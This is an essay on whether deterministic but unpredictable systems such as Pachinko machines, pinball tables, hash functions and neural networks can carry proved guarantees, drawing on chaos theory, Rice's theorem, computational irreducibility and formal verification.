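# Hard Guarantees for Deterministic but Unpredictable Systems: The Pachinko Machine and Neural Networks

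## Determinism, predictability and kinds of guarantee

A Pachinko machine is an upright Japanese gambling game in which small steel balls drop through a field of pins and either land in pockets or run out at the bottom. The pins are fixed and the balls move by ordinary mechanics, but nobody watching a ball leave the top can predict where it will end up. Many systems combine fixed rules with outcomes that people cannot foresee, and large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may well be among them. People who have to rely on such a system need to know whether it can carry a guarantee that holds without exception, or whether its unpredictability leaves only odds and averages. The answer depends on distinctions that everyday speech blurs, beginning with the one between determinism and predictability.

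### Determinism and Laplace's demon

A system is deterministic if the same complete starting state always leads to the same outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the philosopher Carl Hoefer defines determinism for the whole world, saying that given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. Another encyclopedia article, *Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls this condition "unique evolution" and illustrates it with a film that shows the same frames every time it is started from a given frame.

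The word "complete" is important. Hoefer mentions a computer that starts up the same way every time, provided that nobody has changed a file, that someone has set the clock back, and so on. If two start-ups differ, some overlooked part of the state likely differed. Similarly, a coin behaves identically on every toss when experimenters control the launch precisely and shut out interference. Whether the universe as a whole is deterministic remains an open question in physics, and in some odd cases even Newton's laws don't determine what happens next. For a machine, the more modest question is whether it repeats its behavior at its own scale, and even physicists who believe in quantum chance accept that large objects usually do.

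The best-known picture of determinism comes from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence, later named Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing, and can analyse all these data. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace was not promising that people could predict this way, since he wrote a few lines later that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence. The rest of the chapter is about probability, which he took to be relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that we can't follow it only because we know too little.

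In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence calls Laplace's demon a straw man, because Laplace's real subject was ignorance. That is a little strong, since Laplace clearly believed that every event follows necessarily from earlier ones. But Lawrence is right that Laplace expected little of human forecasters.

A system is practically predictable if someone with realistic knowledge and computing power can work out the outcome in advance. Whether it is deterministic doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or computing power. Hoefer concludes that, for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". An idealised billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle is deterministic by construction, but each bounce off the obstacle widens the gap between two nearly identical shots, and after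 several bounces their paths no longer resemble each other. A world can also be predictable in practice without being deterministic. Hoefer describes, for a slightly different purpose, a world where particles spring into existence without any cause, but only once in a thousand years within a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but its astronomers could still forecast eclipses about as well as ours do.

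Hoefer's claim is about finite agents, the only ones available to build or inspect machines. It does not apply to the demon, which has unlimited knowledge and computing power and observes from outside, and so could predict everything in a deterministic world.

### Why a deterministic system can be unpredictable

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) splits the demon's power into three abilities: observing the exact starting state, computing arbitrarily fast, and knowing the true rule for how the system changes. Prediction can fail if any one of them is missing.

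Their working example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, so that r lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that each week's density follows from the last by the rule

r(next week) = 4 × r × (1 − r).

Nothing in this is random, but a small error in r doubles, on average, every week, so a measurement that is off by one part in a million is useless after about twenty weeks. Such growth of tiny differences is called chaos, and falling balls show it too. Frigg and colleagues explain that a forecaster with the right rule but an imperfect measurement can still put a probability distribution over the possible starting densities, run the whole distribution forward, and get odds reliable enough to bet on.

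A forecaster who knows both the starting state and the rule may still be unable to predict the outcome in time, because the computation takes too long. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to learn their outcome is to run them. Running a copy of the system counts as prediction if the copy finishes first, but it gives the outcome for only one starting state.

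A mechanism may also be too complicated to summarise. People can inspect every part, and every step is simple, but no description short enough for a person to reason with reproduces the behaviour of the whole mechanism. People then use a simplified model that is slightly wrong.

The pond example shows how a small error in a model can ruin its forecasts. Frigg and colleagues made the true rule for the fish the formula above plus a small term, and had one forecaster keep using the formula without it. The two rules never disagree by more than 0.005 in a single week. They then ran 1,024 closely spaced starting densities forward under each rule. After two and four weeks, the two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they did not overlap at all, and the forecaster with the wrong rule was giving high odds to things that did not happen. This was a single starting point under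 a rule well known for its chaos, so it shows that a nearly perfect model can mislead badly, but not how often this happens.

The forecaster's odds for the pond were worthless by week eight, but a different kind of statement holds for every future week, namely that the density stays between 0 and 1. If r lies between 0 and 1, then r × (1 − r) is never below 0 or above 1/4, so next week's density also lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to each later week. The bound holds for every possible starting density, so nobody has to measure the fish, and it also holds under the altered rule.

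### Predictions and guarantees

A prediction has the form "f(x) = y for this x", where f is the system, x is a starting state or input, and y is the outcome. The statement about the pond has the form "for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P", where X is a set of cases and P is a property of the outcome. A hard guarantee is a statement of this second form, together with a proof that it holds under stated assumptions.

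A prediction gives the outcome y of one case, whereas a guarantee covers every case in X but may not determine y in any of them. Proving a guarantee requires a feature of f that all the cases share, and such a feature can be found without knowing any outcome. The property P may be demanding ("the answer is correct") or too weak to be useful, and the proof is equally valid either way. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on its specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Appel's *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive* (2015) quotes the computer scientist J. J. Horning: "A program without a specification cannot be incorrect, it can only be surprising."

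The hash function SHA-256, Appel's subject, is a good test case. A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short fingerprint, or digest, which software can use to check that a file hasn't been altered. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), the official US definition of SHA-256, allows any message shorter than 2^64 bits. The function is deterministic and its algorithm is public, but the only known way to predict a digest is to compute it. In hexadecimal, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Computing one digest takes well under a millisecond, but computing the digest of every message is infeasible, because there are more than 10^77 messages of 256 bits alone.

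Every one of those digests is exactly 256 bits long. SHA-256 keeps eight 32-bit numbers, which start at fixed values. It pads the message, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and for each block updates the eight numbers through 64 rounds of shifting, bitwise logic and addition that drops any carry beyond 32 bits. Each round turns eight 32-bit numbers into eight 32-bit numbers. After the last block, the function writes the eight numbers side by side, which gives 8 × 32 = 256 bits. This proof doesn't depend on the value of any bit.

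Appel proved much more than a fixed output length. He took the SHA-256 program from OpenSSL, a widely used open-source security library, and proved that it computes what the standard prescribes. As is usual for proofs about programs, his shows that if a stated condition holds before the program runs, another holds afterwards. A proof-checking program called Coq verified every step. Appel notes that the proof does not cover the processor hardware, the assembler that turns assembly language into machine code, or whether the program's running time leaks secrets. Within those limits, the guarantee holds for every permitted message.

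Appel could not prove that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, which would make its digests as patternless as they look. He writes that nobody knows how to prove this even on paper. The program has been proved correct, but the evidence that SHA-256 is unpredictable is many years of failed attempts to find a pattern. Correctness proofs have since become ordinary engineering. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides from the OpenSSL Conference, estimates that a verified implementation probably exists for any modern cryptographic algorithm. Since version 3.12, the programming language Python has used verified code for SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, when OpenSSL does not provide an implementation. Cryptographers have a large advantage because somebody has already written the specification.

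When no proof covers every case, a weaker, statistical guarantee may still be possible. This is a proved bound on how often a system f fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution D. If x is drawn from D, the probability that f(x) violates the property P is at most ε. The system can be deterministic, because the chance enters through the draw of x. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 cases independently from D and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the probability of this result would be at most 0.999^3000, which is just under 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

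That statement allows for failures and applies only to cases drawn from D. The bound offers no protection against someone who searches for an adversarial input, meaning an input chosen to make the system fail, because that person is not drawing from D. Laplace made a related distinction: he put certainty on the same scale as probability, with an event's probability reaching one when all the cases favour it, but added that a mind with a rigorous proof may be in an essentially different state from one that still sees a small source of error.

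### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. A layer that does this computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input list and W and b hold the weights. The output of one layer is the input of the next. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Developers then normally freeze the weights, which makes the network a fixed function. The same input then gives the same output, apart from small rounding effects on real hardware.

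A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. A separate sampling step then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Random draws are one reason the same question can get different answers, but the network itself is still deterministic. On a computer, the draws usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the question is only part of the complete starting state. The same seed, weights and text produce the same answer, apart from rounding differences. Someone who has all three can know the starting state exactly and can often run the computation in seconds,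 but has no summary of its billions of multiplications short enough to show what the model will do with text that nobody has tried.

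## What a Pachinko machine can and cannot guarantee

### Comparing networks to ball machines

Neil Lawrence's *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (2016) compares neural networks to Pachinko machines. The input, say a photograph of a face, is the ball. Each layer of the network is a row of pins, and the weights are the positions of the pins. Facebook's face-recognition network DeepFace had more than 120 million weights, so its machine would need as many pins. To train it, an engineer drops in a picture and, if the ball comes out in the wrong place, moves all the pins a little and tries again.

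Lawrence was worried about how much data deep networks need. A Pachinko score depends heavily on tiny differences in the launch, and he expected deep networks to be similarly sensitive to tiny differences in their input. A company with millions of pictures can train this sensitivity away by trying many subtle variations. Doctors who study a rare disease can't, because they will never have enough patients. He proposed treating the ball's path as uncertain during training and arranging the pins so that many nearby paths lead to the right answer. That may well make a network more reliable when data are scarce, but Lawrence was not addressing safety and drew no conclusion about what anyone could guarantee.

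A commenter at The Bulwark, an American political news site, uses the machine to discuss explanations. The commenter imagines a board with a million balls and a million pegs, and a switch that sets something off if more than twenty balls land in a certain slot. A hundred balls land there. A film of the run shows every bounce, but a reporter would learn very little from it about why the slot filled up. If the board has a funnel just above the slot, one sentence about the funnel is enough to explain the result. The commenter concludes that people can understand the design of such a system even when they can't hope to follow its mechanics. This also stops short of guarantees, but a proof can use a feature like a funnel because it acts on every ball that enters it, whatever the ball did higher up.

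The blog post *LLM randomness part1* (2025) comes closer to a conclusion about guarantees, but its ball machine, a marble run, represents ordinary software rather than language models. Engineers fix ordinary software when it goes wrong. The post compares language models to sheepdogs, which handlers control with leashes, and therefore recommends bounds and guardrails for them. It also warns that the comparison may mislead people into thinking that the models are inherently random, and its answer to whether they are is "No, but also Yes".

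### How quickly a ball becomes unpredictable

Expert Pachinko players can foresee a small shift in a machine's odds over many balls, though predicting a single ball is far harder. According to Steven Poole's *Trigger Happy* (2000), a book about video games, experts walk the halls looking for machines whose pins the balls have slightly bent, because these pay out more often, and the operators hammer the pins straight at closing time.

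Heninger (2023) worked out how much harder in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, using a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. The ball bounces between the disks without losing speed. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose two balls approach a disk along parallel lines a tiny distance d apart. They strike it at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, its surface faces in slightly different directions at those points. The difference is an angle of at least d/R (in radians). A ball leaves the disk as light leaves a mirror, so this angle doubles, and the two outgoing paths diverge by at least 2d/R. The balls then travel at least L before they reach another disk, and by that time the gap between them has grown:

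new gap ≥ L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

After N collisions, the gap is at least 5^N times its original size. If it starts at 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, 12 collisions multiply it by at least 244 million, to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk squarely while the other misses it.

Better equipment doesn't help much against this kind of growth. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict the ball's path for about four collisions. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more.

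Heninger treats the atom's width as a limit on precision set by quantum mechanics, because measuring a ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. This is too pessimistic for an 80-gram steel ball, because the quantum limit only starts to matter at distances millions of times smaller than an atom, which would allow roughly ten more collisions. Vibration, dust and the roughness of the metal would ruin the forecast long before that, so the exact number 12 matters little. How fast errors grow also depends on the layout. The online edition of Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* shows idealised balls falling through an array of round pegs, with small differences in direction roughly doubling at each bounce. At that rate, an error the width of an atom would take about 28 bounces to grow to 2 cm.

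Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could keep such a ball in play between the disks for long. A reply under the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that unstable systems are also easy to steer. Professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp. When two shots start close enough together, the gap between them grows at least fivefold per collision. Heninger proved this for every such pair without following any particular ball around the table.

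### What holds for every ball

The same kind of reasoning gives more useful results about where balls can go. Akitaya, Demaine and colleagues studied an idealised machine in *Pachinko* (2016), in which the ball never bounces. It falls straight down until it hits a pin, rolls off on the side where its centre lies, and falls straight down again. If it lands exactly on the centre of a pin, it rolls left or right with equal probability. If it wedges between two pins, it stays there.

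For any arrangement of pins they draw what they call a Pachinko graph. It has a dot for the starting point, a dot for each pin, and a dot for each place where a ball can finish. An arrow joins two dots if a ball can go directly from one to the other. Every arrow then has two properties:

- It leads downward. A ball that rolled off one pin onto another at the same height or higher would wedge between them and stop.
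- It covers less than one ball width sideways. A ball that has rolled off a pin falls with that pin touching its side, and it can't move sideways again until it meets another pin. The next pin must therefore be directly below some part of the ball.

All arrows lead downward, so no ball can hit the same pin twice, and every ball finishes after at most as many hits as there are pins. Each hit moves a ball sideways by less than one ball width, so k hits move it by less than k ball widths. We can therefore use the number of rows to mark out a region that no ball will leave, without working out any ball's path.

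A program can also calculate the odds from the graph. Starting at the top, it adds up the probability that arrives at each pin and passes it on along the outgoing arrows, of which there are at most two. Akitaya and colleagues show that for n pins this takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, which grows only slightly faster than n. Listing every path would take far longer, since a triangular board with 100 rows has 5,050 pins but about 10^30 paths. The program doesn't have to list them because once paths meet at a pin, it only needs their total probability.

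Some facts about averages also hold for every board. If the ball hits every pin dead centre, its average landing position is directly below the starting point, however the pins are arranged. This is because each pin added at the bottom of a board takes the balls that would have landed in one column and sends half of them one column to the left and half one column to the right, which leaves the average unchanged. So no such board can send a quarter of its balls to one side and three quarters the same distance to the other.

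### A board with ten rows

This example uses a triangular board with one pin in the top row, two in the next, and so on down to ten in the bottom row, with eleven bins underneath. Each pin shifts the ball half a ball width to the left or right with equal probability. The ball hits one pin in each row, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely paths. The table shows how many of these paths end in each bin, for the plain board and for a board with one altered pin.

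| Bin, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain board | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| With a ramp above bin 1 | 0 | 11 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |

On the plain board, the best guess is the middle bin, and it is wrong about three times in four. The left end bin gets 1 ball in 1,024 on average, because a ball only reaches it by going left ten times in a row. But no ball misses the eleven bins, because ten shifts of half a ball width add up to at most five ball widths in either direction, and the bins cover that whole range.

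Replacing the leftmost pin of the bottom row with a ramp that sends every ball to the right makes bin 1 unreachable. Akitaya and colleagues build such ramps out of closely spaced pins, and real Pachinko machines have them too. Two of the 1,024 paths reach this spot. On the plain board, one goes on to bin 1 and the other to bin 2. With the ramp, both go to bin 2, so the number of paths ending there rises from 10 to 11. It is almost exactly as hard as before to guess where a ball will land.

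Someone who only watched the balls might never notice the change. If 1,000 balls fall through the plain board, there is about a 38% chance that the left end bin stays empty. An empty bin after a long run is therefore weak evidence that balls can't reach it, but inspecting the one pin above it shows whether they can.

The 0 in the table also depends on fewer assumptions than the 11. The 11 is correct only if every ordinary pin is perfectly fair and no bounce influences the next, and real pins meet neither condition. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Can Arise From Determinism*, the marble's direction at each peg depends on its exact position, its angle, and small flaws in the peg's surface. *Galton's Quincunx* (Judd, 2006) presents evidence that successive bounces on such boards are almost certainly not independent. If so, most of the figures in the table are inaccurate for a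 physical board. The 0 remains correct as long as balls roll and don't jump, because the only way into bin 1 is over the ramp.

A builder can also turn the odds into a hard guarantee. Quanta Magazine mentions boards with gates in place of pegs, where each gate flips after a ball passes, sending the next ball the other way. If any 1,024 consecutive balls fall through a ten-row board of gates, every gate receives an even number of them and so sends exactly half each way. Exactly one of the 1,024 lands in the left end bin, whatever the gates' starting positions.

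### When the balls bounce

Steel balls bounce, so the rule that a ball only moves downward does not hold for them. Mathematicians have studied the extreme case in which the balls lose no energy and the board extends downward forever. *Fractality of the non-equilibrium stationary states of open volume-preserving systems* (Barra, Gaspard and Gilbert, 2009) describes a result by Chernov and Dolgopyat that however far such a ball has fallen, it will return to the top with probability one. *Diffusion in the Lorentz gas* (Dettmann, 2014) adds that it does so infinitely often. The limit on the number of hits therefore no longer holds in this setting, and neither does the limit on sideways movement that depends on it.

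The conservation of energy still gives two bounds. A ball can only gain speed by losing height, so if it starts with speed v₀, then after falling a distance h its speed is at most

√(v₀² + 2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². By the same reasoning it can't climb more than v₀²/2g above the point where it started. On a board one metre tall, a ball that starts from rest will never rise above its starting point and never move faster than about 4.4 metres per second. Friction and soft bounces only lower these limits. The proof does assume that nothing on the board adds energy, so a motorised spinner or the kicking bumper of a pinball table would spoil it.

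Real boards fall somewhere between rolling and perfect bouncing. Kozlov and Mitrofanova (2003), in *Galton Board*, simulated 100,000 balls at a time and varied how much of its speed a ball keeps when it hits a nail head-on. With nails of a certain size, two gaps opened in the familiar bell curve as the bounces became softer. The gaps were deepest when the balls kept about 70% of their speed, and disappeared as the bounces softened further. When the balls started evenly spread across the opening at the top, they piled up towards the edges and left gaps near the centre. Odds calculated for rolling balls would have been badly wrong for these boards.

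The simulations also show the difference between balls happening to stay in a region and being unable to leave it. Some balls reached the side walls on a small board, but none did on a board twice as wide and twice as tall. If none of 100,000 independent balls reaches a wall, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 would do so in the long run, provided that later balls start in the same way as the simulated ones. A solid wall keeps every ball in, including any that are fired sideways.

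The ramp above the left end bin is less reliable, because a bouncy ball could bounce off a neighbouring pin and over the ramp. A lid that leaves no gap as wide as a ball would keep the bin empty however the balls bounce, however they are launched and wherever the pins are. The guarantee then depends on the lid being strong enough and staying in place, rather than on how balls move.

### Where the analogy fails

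A Pachinko ball is unpredictable largely because nobody can measure it well enough. Neural networks don't have this problem, since anyone with access can copy the weights and the input exactly and run them again. On commercial services the second answer may differ, mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with the load, according to an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). But this is an engineering problem, and no atomic-scale limit prevents fixing it. Heninger's limit of a dozen collisions therefore doesn't apply to networks. Sensitivity can still matter, because two nearly identical questions may get very different answers even when the operator knows both exactly.

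The pins are a bigger difficulty. On the ten-row board, somebody placed the ramp deliberately, and it affects only two bins. Akitaya and colleagues give a method for starting from any list of odds in halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and laying out pins that produce it, provided ramps are allowed. Nobody can set the weights of a large network this way. Training adjusts them all together, and a change to one weight in an early layer can affect every output. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives the example of a network that recognises cats, where the ability is spread over many parameters and in general nobody can restate it as logical rules. This weakens the comment at The Bulwark. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure, but if a trained network contains a funnel, somebody has to find it because nobody put it there deliberately.

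A network also has far more dimensions than a Pachinko machine. A ball has one sideways position, so a left wall and a right wall are enough to confine it. Lawrence himself pointed out that a layer of a real network holds many numbers at once, as if the pins stood in a space with many dimensions. Even a tiny black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots can take about 10^236 forms. A proof can cover the 10^30 paths through the Pachinko graph because they keep meeting at the same few thousand pins. Different inputs to a network seldom produce exactly the same list of numbers halfway through, so this shortcut is mostly unavailable, and a proof has to deal with whole ranges of numbers at a time.

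With a language model, it is also harder to say which bin should stay empty. When the model picks its next token, the closest thing to a bin is a token in its vocabulary. The usual formula for turning the network's final numbers into probabilities gives every token some chance of being picked, as Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Because It Doesn't Have To* (2026). The program around the network can add a ramp by removing a token from the list before the draw, so that the token never appears. But people usually worry about what a model's answers mean, and a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. So "no dangerous instructions" is not yet a complete specification in the way that "no ball in bin 1" is.

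The chaos of a Pachinko board protects the parlour, because a player can't aim well enough to choose the bin. It protects a neural network much less, because an attacker can type an input exactly and, if the weights are public, try millions of inputs on a private copy first. An outcome that occurs once in 1,024 ordinary cases may then occur every time the attacker wants it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary and that the harm has to be physically impossible. On the ten-row board, an opponent who could place each ball perfectly would invalidate every figure in the first row of the table, but could still never get a rolling ball past the ramp into bin 1.

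## The case that unpredictability rules out hard guarantees

Anyone who inspects the ramp on the ten-row board can see that no rolling ball will reach bin 1. People who think that unpredictability rules out hard guarantees doubt that a large AI system contains anything as easy to reason about as the ramp. Some go further and argue that such guarantees are mathematically impossible. They can cite theorems, including one about pinball.

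### No program can check every program

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two apart in every case. If such a checker existed, we could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call the problem of determining whether a program finishes the halting problem, and they call a question undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

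Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost everything a program might do. It covers properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. Two such properties are "never prints the word 'yes'" and "never recommends poison".

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum post arguing that safe AI may be impossible in principle, gives a version of the proof. For any program T, we can build a new program that runs T silently and then does the forbidden thing if and only if T finishes. A checker that could always detect forbidden behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

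### A pinball table that computes

Such theorems can matter even for a ball on a table. *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (Adejoh, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised pinball table that can carry out any computation. The ball is a point that moves in straight lines without friction. It meets straight walls, walls curved like a satellite dish, one-way gates, and bumpers or moving walls that change its speed on a fixed schedule. The question is whether a ball with a given starting position and speed will ever hit a given target.

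The ball carries two numbers: how far to the side it crosses a certain line, and how late it crosses. Each number stores a stack, which is a list of 0s and 1s that can only change at its top end. The stack 101, for example, is the binary fraction 0.101, or 0.625 in ordinary decimals. If x is the stored number, three operations are enough:

- To put a 0 on top, replace x with x/2.
- To put a 1 on top, replace x with (x + 1)/2.
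- To take the top digit off, double x. If the result is less than 1, the digit was 0. Otherwise the digit was 1, and the table subtracts 1 from the result.

Putting a 1 on top of 101 changes 0.625 (0.101 in binary) to 0.8125 (0.1101). On the table, a pair of curved walls halves or doubles the ball's distance to the side. The curve makes all the possible paths equally long, so the ball's timing, and with it the other stack, doesn't change. A pair of bumpers halves or doubles the delay by changing the ball's speed for part of the way. After a doubling, a ball whose top digit was 1 arrives at a different place or time from a ball whose top digit was 0, and the walls send the two along different routes.

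Two stacks are enough to imitate any computer, because one can hold everything to the left of the computer's current position in its memory and the other everything to the right. Somebody can therefore lay out a table that runs any chosen program and put the target where the ball goes if the program finishes. No general method can determine whether the ball will hit the target. This is true even though the starting position and the rules are known exactly, so chaos is not the cause. Even Laplace's demon could not always predict the outcome if it had to finish its calculation in a finite number of steps.

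A real table could not do this for long. Each digit on a stack halves the scale at which the ball's position matters. If the range of positions is one centimetre wide, the 27th digit corresponds to a distance smaller than the width of an atom. Adejoh and colleagues assume unlimited precision and perfect reflection, and they leave open what friction, the size of the ball and random disturbances would change.

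In the toy Turing Tumble, marbles roll down a board of ramps, toggles and gears. Each marble flips the toggles it passes, which changes the route of later marbles. *Turing Tumble is Turing-Complete* (2021) proves that the toy could imitate any computer if it had an infinitely long board and an unlimited supply of pieces. The real toy has only finitely many arrangements, so we can always find out whether a marble will reach a certain exit. We run the toy until a marble gets there or an earlier arrangement repeats.

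But this can take a very long time, because even 50 toggles have about 10^15 arrangements. If the number of marbles is modest, a computer can follow them one by one in reasonable time. If the number may grow exponentially with the size of the board, the question becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no method can answer all such questions quickly, but nobody has proved it.

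### One machine built to be provable

All these theorems rule out a single method that works for every machine. But a guarantee only has to hold for one machine, and its designers can choose one they can reason about. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* raises this objection to its own argument, noting that no general method can recognise every reliable calculator, yet engineers build them. Appel's proof about SHA-256 is another example, because it covers a program written in C, a language to which Rice's theorem fully applies.

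Summaries of Turing's work often miss this. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two researchers who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it to be impossible to ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. But Appel ensured such a property without running the program on any message. Running a program doesn't always help either, because a program that hasn't finished yet may still finish later.

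A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer in every case, but not one that outputs "proved" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise. Developers who get "unknown" can change the design and run the checker again.

There is a harder version of the argument, which concerns single machines. As Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out, for any formal system of mathematics there is some particular program that runs forever although the system can't prove it. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines limits of this kind with chaos. If a small error ε grows by a factor of e^λ at every step, a forecast stays within a tolerance δ for only about

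T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε)

steps. Ganguly argues that an AI agent can't in general work out its own T, and suggests that absolute guarantees may be out of reach for advanced agents.

That suggestion goes well beyond the argument. Ganguly claims only that at least one possible agent has a true property of this kind that it can't prove, so we can't conclude anything about a particular agent. Even if an agent can't prove such a property about itself, someone else may be able to prove something about the agent. A guarantee is also possible when T is short. In the fish pond, for example, the bound on the density of fish always holds, even though forecasts fail within weeks.

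*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* ends its discussion of calculators by arguing that anyone who promises that an AI system is safe would at least have to show that it can't run arbitrary programs. This requirement is too strong, because the pinball table can run arbitrary programs and some facts about it are still certain. If x lies between 0 and 1, then each of the three stack operations gives another number between 0 and 1. The ball therefore starts every operation inside the same strip of the table, whatever program the table is running and however long it has been running, even though nobody can decide in general whether the ball will hit the target.

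A neural network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input resembles the toy in the box. It performs a fixed number of steps and stops, and it has only finitely many possible inputs, so every precise question about its outputs is decidable in principle. Adejoh and colleagues mention an older proof that a finite neural network can simulate any computer. But that network feeds its results back into itself and, like the pinball table, needs numbers with unlimited digits, whereas real networks round every number.

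An AI agent that can save notes and read them later could imitate any computer if it had unlimited storage. There would then be no general way to determine whether such an agent will ever take a given action. Real storage is limited, so this result doesn't strictly apply, but even a 1,000-byte note can take about 10^2408 forms, far too many to check one by one.

### When the only way to know is to run it

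Even when a question about a system is decidable, there may be no faster way to answer it than to run the system. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility and conjectured that most complicated processes have it. His favourite examples are elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

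Zwirn and Delahaye turned the idea into an exact definition. If a row starts with a single black cell, the pattern after n steps is at most 2n + 1 cells wide, and simulating all the steps takes about n² updates. Some rules have a shortcut. Rule 158, for example, produces a simple repeating pattern, so a program can write out the millionth row in about two million steps instead of a trillion. Roughly, a rule is irreducible if every program that can produce any row must compute all the earlier rows in order, or data from which it could quickly recover them. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can produce the rows of such a rule faster than simulating every step. They leave open whether any of the 256 rules meets this definition. Rule 30, whose pattern looks random, is a candidate because nobody knows a shortcut for it.

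Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a similar claim about large neural networks. He argues that engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. His example is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, its next answer could be wrong. We trust a pocket calculator because a simple theory of how it works lets us prove that it is right for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a large network is like the table, because the only theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network. He concludes that nobody can prove any general property of the network, because a tiny change in the input might change the output completely, so safety has to come from a guardrail around it.

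Worden is right that no short theory predicts what a large network will do, but his conclusion doesn't follow. SHA-256 is just as sensitive to its input, and Appel's proof still holds. Worden could answer that SHA-256 has a short description and a trained network doesn't. This is a serious difficulty that may make proofs about networks very long or too hard to find. They are still possible, because a computer can work through a proof that involves every weight, even if no person could follow it.

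One of Worden's examples also counts against him. A steam locomotive is a complicated machine, but it runs on rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields and beaches. Engineers can rely on that limit without predicting anything about the engine.

### Coarse descriptions of irreducible systems

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for properties of this kind in cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a new rule that predicts the coarse cells N steps ahead. The new rule had to be exactly right for every possible starting row a:

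C(F^N(a)) = G(C(a)),

where F is one step of the original rule, C replaces the blocks with coarse cells, and G is one step of the new rule. In other words, running the system and then blurring the picture must give the same result as blurring first and then running the new rule.

They found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The remaining 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped.

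Rule 146 shows what a coarse description can and can't predict. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The pattern looks random, but checking all 32 possible patterns of five cells shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Every run of three or more black cells therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of that length ever forms. If the longest run at the start is 300 cells, no three neighbouring cells are ever all black from step 149 onwards.

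Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of rule 146 that uses blocks of three cells and describes this shrinking but omits all the smaller details. Two starting rows that differ in a single block can have the same coarse future, while the difference between their detailed futures spreads along the row without limit.

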